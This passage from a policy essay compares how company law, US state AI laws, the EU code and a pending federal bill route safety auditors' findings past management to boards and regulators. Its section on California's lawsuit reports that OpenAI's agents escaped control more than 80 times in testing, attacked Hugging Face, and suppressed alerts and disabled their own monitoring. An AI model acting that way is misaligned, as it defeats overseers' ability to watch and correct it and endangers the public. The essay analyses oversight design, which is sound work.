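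Goodfire's findings would go first to the OpenAI researchers whose work they concern. These researchers could fix any problems quickly, but they also have the strongest reasons to explain them away. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer would give its owners a strong financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

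METR's November assessment is the closest thing so far to a published result from embedded work, and it began before either promise. Transluce's six weeks will run into January 2027, and Apollo's four months will last until March at the earliest. If Transluce's full report contains something alarming about an internal model, outsiders will struggle to see how the committee responds, because its proceedings are confidential.

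## Laws that fix who audits and who must be told

The developers and their assessors set the terms of the embedded assessments themselves, so they can change them or let them lapse. A law can take the choice of auditor away from management or require the auditor to report to someone above management, and the developer and auditor can't agree to ignore it. US company law has done both for financial accounts for more than twenty years. The first AI laws copy only parts of it.

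### How company law gets bad news past management

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after executives at Enron and WorldCom had concealed the true state of their companies' accounts. For companies listed on a US stock exchange, it creates this sequence of duties:

1. The company forms an audit committee of directors who take no money from it except their directors' pay.
2. The committee hires the auditor, sets the fee, oversees the work and settles any disagreement between the auditor and management about the accounts.
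3. The auditor reports directly to the committee. The report includes the other acceptable ways of treating the figures that the auditor discussed with management, and which one the auditor preferred.
4. The committee sets up a procedure for complaints about accounting, and employees must be able to complain anonymously.
5. The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company has to pay them.

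The company still pays the auditor, but the executives whose figures it checks can no longer dismiss it. The third duty would be especially useful in AI risk assessment. Suppose a model stays below a threshold when it gets one attempt at each task but crosses it with 20. Under an equivalent rule, the assessor would have to tell the directors that both methods were defensible, that management chose one attempt, and that the assessor would have given the model 20.

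Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, covers what happens when an auditor finds signs of an illegal act:

1. The auditor works out whether the act probably took place and how it could affect the accounts.
2. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor tells the appropriate managers as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee knows.
3. The auditor reports to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, nobody has taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure would justify a qualified opinion or a resignation.
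4. The board has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, and to send the auditor a copy of its notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may also resign, but it must send the report either way.

The last two steps work because the board's silence triggers them. A board that wants more time knows that the SEC will hear within about two days anyway. The auditor can also tell an angry client that the law required the report, and private plaintiffs can't sue the auditor over the report's contents.

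The third step is the weak point because all three of its conditions are matters of judgement, and an auditor who wants to keep the client can sincerely conclude that management's response was timely. Auditors have sent the SEC few of these reports, perhaps because boards usually act before the deadline applies, or because auditors rarely let themselves reach the third step. An AI version would also need a different trigger, because a model can be very dangerous even if no one has broken the law.

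### When shareholders can sue directors for not knowing

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so their directors owe the duty of oversight that Delaware's courts have developed since the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of the company's main risks, and they must not consciously ignore what they learn from it. If they fail, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf.

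*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products killed three people in a listeria outbreak. According to the complaint, managers had received several alarming reports about contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it, though the directors did hear some favourable news. Delaware's Supreme Court held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that makes only food, and that a court could infer bad faith if the board had made no effort to monitor it.

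Two years later, a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that managers reported to the board on safety only when they chose to, and that employees' safety complaints had no way of reaching the directors. The court let the main claims against the directors go ahead.

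These suits are hard to win. The judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Directors aren't liable for carelessness, so shareholders have to show that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Shareholders usually have to build that case from board minutes before they can question anyone. The Blue Bell case settled for $60 million and the Boeing case for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees.

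A court would probably treat the danger of a frontier developer's models as mission critical too. But the directors' duty is mainly to have a reporting system, and a modest one may be enough. A safety committee that meets regularly and is briefed by executives would give directors a better defence than Blue Bell's had, even if the executives left out the testers' doubts. In 2023 a Delaware court ruled that executives also owe a duty of oversight, which includes passing serious warnings upwards. That helps a little, but an executive who has sincerely explained a warning away won't think there is anything to pass on. The suits compensate the company for its own losses, so harm to outsiders counts only as far as it costs the company money.

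### California's anonymous reports

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies most of its duties to "large frontier developers", which trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. (A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.)

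The law also requires employee reports to reach the board. A large developer must let employees who work on serious safety incidents report a danger or a breach of the law anonymously. It must update the employee on its investigation every month, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors accused in a report do not receive it.

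A warning sent by this route could reach the directors after the model is on sale, as with Anthropic's quarterly updates. Other executives also see the reports, and nothing prevents them from doing so before the directors. Anonymity may also give little protection if only three people ran the test in question.

Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but are protected from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause to believe it. A tester with a hunch could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim for retaliation under the new law. The law doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators. Institute for Law & AI also criticises the fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500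 million takes in that much in about eleven minutes. But employees can also sue for retaliation, which could cost the company much more.

Another clause applies more directly to motivated reasoning. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Sincere belief, which is a defence to fraud, is therefore not enough. The state's attorney general could argue that no reasonable developer would have stopped testing so early, but would first have to find out how the testers reached their conclusion. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

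The law only requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties, not to be audited. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this requirement a "self-described policy commitment".

### A register of auditors without a duty to hire one

California added two laws about the auditors themselves in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says the bill requires a state agency to certify verification organisations by 1 January 2028.

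AB 1405 defines independence in more detail than most AI rules. According to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters, registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or stop their own employees from blowing the whistle. They also may not take on an audit if they have any financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. If auditors break the rules, the state can remove them from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

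These laws resemble the accreditation that Desai wanted, and they could make it harder to pass off a consultant as an auditor. But they appear to regulate whom a developer may hire without requiring it to hire anyone, so a company that expects unwelcome findings could avoid an audit altogether.

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its legislature passed the law, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Under the text of Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an audit goes as follows:

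1. Every year, a large frontier developer hires a third party with experience of employing or contracting specialists in AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the law makes the developer publish. It can require the auditor to read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking.
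3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The report also has to describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

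The ban on result-based pay is useful but limited, because the developer can still hire a different auditor next year. The meaning of "financial interest" is also not entirely clear. The article posted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Such credits are probably harmless if they only cover the cost of the work, but an auditor that also used them for its own research would stand to lose that benefit.

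The law differs most from Sarbanes-Oxley in not specifying who within the company hires the auditor or receives the report, so management can do both. Directors must receive employees' anonymous complaints every quarter, under a clause that closely follows California's, but the law does not entitle them to the audit report.

DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy of the report either, although the developer must keep one for as long as it deploys a model and for five years after that. The developer must describe and justify its redactions. But if an auditor wrote that testers had ignored a worrying result, the developer might be able to remove the details as a trade secret, and no official could routinely check whether that was fair.

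A developer that receives a bad report has no duty to follow the auditor's recommendations or delay a release. But the attorney general can sue a developer for violating its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations. A published audit finding of a violation would make such a case much easier.

The law could support either reading that the White House accord left open. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which mostly requires the developer to write a framework and follow it. But that section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor can hardly confirm compliance without judging whether the risk report is misleading. A careful auditor could therefore examine how many attempts the testers allowed, though one who wanted to be hired again could interpret the ban more narrowly.

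Illinois already requires each large developer to pay the state its share of the cost of administering the law. The legislature could add audit fees to that charge and have the agency choose the auditors. This would be a better way to pay auditors and would come close to the system that worked in Gujarat.

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, requires no audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as following one template, to which Illinois added the audit. New York's main contribution is a new office within its financial regulator to oversee developers and receive their accounts of their own safety work. The office may learn enough to doubt those accounts, but the law gives it no independent check on them.

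### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act's duties that the code addresses have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

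The chapter requires signatories to test their models internally and to have qualified, independent outsiders test them too. The developer chooses the outsiders, and can skip external testing if it looked for qualified evaluators in good time and found none, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second exception makes sense for a small update, but the developer judges whether it applies before any outsider has seen the model.

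The regulator has better access in the EU than in Illinois. Before releasing a model, the developer normally sends the EU's AI Office its report on the model's risks, without redactions except where national security law requires them. A developer that removes an embarrassing paragraph from the public version must therefore still expect an official to read that paragraph. The AI Office also gets the outside evaluators' reports if they are available.

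The code also deals with the board more directly than the state laws do. Signatories assign oversight of these risks to a supervisory board or another independent body. They also make someone, such as the head of internal audit, responsible for assuring this body that the company's risk assessments are adequate. This is close to Schuett's proposal, but the body can be a council instead of the directors, and the code doesn't stop management from reading the assurance first.

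If the developer judges the risk unacceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model. It makes this judgement itself but must explain its reasoning to the AI Office, which can investigate, demand changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model or have it withdrawn. None of the state laws gives an official that power.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

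The bill would require an independent organisation to decide whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That is a harder question than auditors face in Illinois, where a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework that would fail this test. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

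Fathom, a non-profit, developed and campaigns for a scheme in which the government would license several competing verifiers and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field" (Fathom, 2026). Competition should encourage better methods, but it will also reward leniency if developers choose among the verifiers. The threat of losing a licence is supposed to prevent leniency, but without regular rechecks a bad verifier might keep its licence until an AI model it had cleared caused a disaster.

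Fathom wants the bill to let the government push companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Under the current bill, officials could apparently do little for some time after an auditor found a serious weakness.

| Rule and date in force | Who picks and pays the checker | Meaning of independence | Who receives the findings | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
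| California SB 53: January 2026 | No audit required | Not defined | Officers and directors get staff reports quarterly | The company updates the employee monthly |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: signed September 2026; certification by January 2028 | Apparently no duty to hire one | No conflicting interests or job talks (AB 1405) | Unclear | Unclear; the state can strike off a bad auditor |
| Illinois SB 315: January 2027; audits from January 2028 | The developer does both | No financial interest or result-based pay | The developer; the state and public get a redacted copy | Possible fines; no duty to delay a release |
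| New York RAISE Act: January 2027 | No audit required | Not defined | The state gets the developer's own reports | Possible fines |
| EU code: legal duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The developer picks; payment is left open | No dependence on the developer or control by it | The AI Office | The developer must act on unacceptable risk; officials can restrict the model |
| FRONTIER Act: pending | Apparently the developer picks a licensed verifier; payment unclear | A government licence | Unclear | Unclear; officials could act if catastrophe is imminent |

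None of these rules has a deadline like section 10A's. An auditor in Illinois who finds that executives are concealing a dangerous result puts the finding in a report to the company, but has no duty to tell the board or the state directly.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 was in force at the time of the attack, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. An attack that injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage may not qualify unless the models also deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

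The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta describing the attack as "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and rapid development before safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also accused the company of a lack of transparency. He pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

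Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026) states that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. This allegation is the most relevant to reporting lines, but it has the weakest sourcing. Neither the Associated Press report nor AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions it, so it needs better confirmation. It would fit the three dismissed researchers' account of their treatment, but OpenAI denies having dismissed anyone for raising such concerns.

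OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions. Other developers have reported similar incidents, so this is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI is unusually reckless, but it doesn't address how warnings are passed on inside the company.

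The suit names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. The Foundation's directors include the members of the Safety and Security Committee, so the case could reveal how many of the 80 incidents the committee heard about, and when. If it heard about few of them, its briefings are inadequate, and if it heard about most, the harder question is why testing continued in the same way.

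No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported them. California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would come to only $200,000 per defendant. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers a statement misled. The order to change practices could also matter more than the money.

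### Audits that only tick boxes

A compulsory audit can become a routine in which the auditor checks that documents exist and the company files the result. The California Chamber of Commerce made a related objection to an early draft of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing, the Chamber's representative called the bill premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and warned that a register would promote "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but it is right that AI auditing lacks such standards.

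The Illinois law is open to the objection for another reason. The auditor compares the company's conduct with a framework that the company wrote, so each specific promise gives the company another way to fail. A promise to allow at least 20 attempts at every task is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate elicitation". The audit could therefore lead companies to write vaguer frameworks. A legislature could counter this by requiring every framework to state a few things in numbers, such as the results that count as crossing a threshold and the minimum amount of testing.

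Even a routine audit can catch some problems. If testers rerun only alarming results, an auditor will notice just by comparing the log with the written procedure. But a routine audit can't settle whether a model is too dangerous to release, so a sensible law would require a plain check of the records every year and a smaller number of open-ended investigations by assessors the company didn't choose.

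### Warnings as evidence

The other main objection is that written warnings can become evidence against a company. If a tester writes that a model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, a plaintiff's lawyer may ask for that memo first. Company lawyers may therefore advise staff to raise concerns by phone, and the board would then receive a file with no warnings in it. Florida's suit against OpenAI is the kind of case these lawyers fear. Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* that the state's attorney general said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings.

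California's suit makes the worry more concrete, because much of the state's case comes from OpenAI's own statements. The company counted the 80 incidents itself and published the finding about disabled monitoring. Another developer might conclude that counting less carefully is safer.

But missing records can also hurt directors, as they did at Blue Bell, where the minutes contained so little about food safety. A company that records a warning and acts on it is in a strong position under either kind of law. Managers are most tempted to keep a warning out of writing when they expect to reject it, which is also when directors most need to read it.

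Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk of reporting problems honestly without excusing the conduct reported. Section 10A protects auditors from private lawsuits over their reports to the board. US pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA's confidential reporting system can usually avoid a penalty for them. Illinois exempts staff complaints and unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, though not from use in court. A stronger rule could bar plaintiffs from using a tester's written concern to prove that a company was at fault, but still let them use the test results and evidence of what executives did next. The protection would have to be narrow, because companies would try to present other embarrassing documents as safety concerns.

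Relying less on what people choose to write down would also help. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. Test software can log every run automatically, including runs that someone later discards, so that no employee has to decide whether to create evidence. California and Illinois require developers to keep unredacted versions of what they publish for at least five years, but neither state has a similar rule for the underlying test logs.
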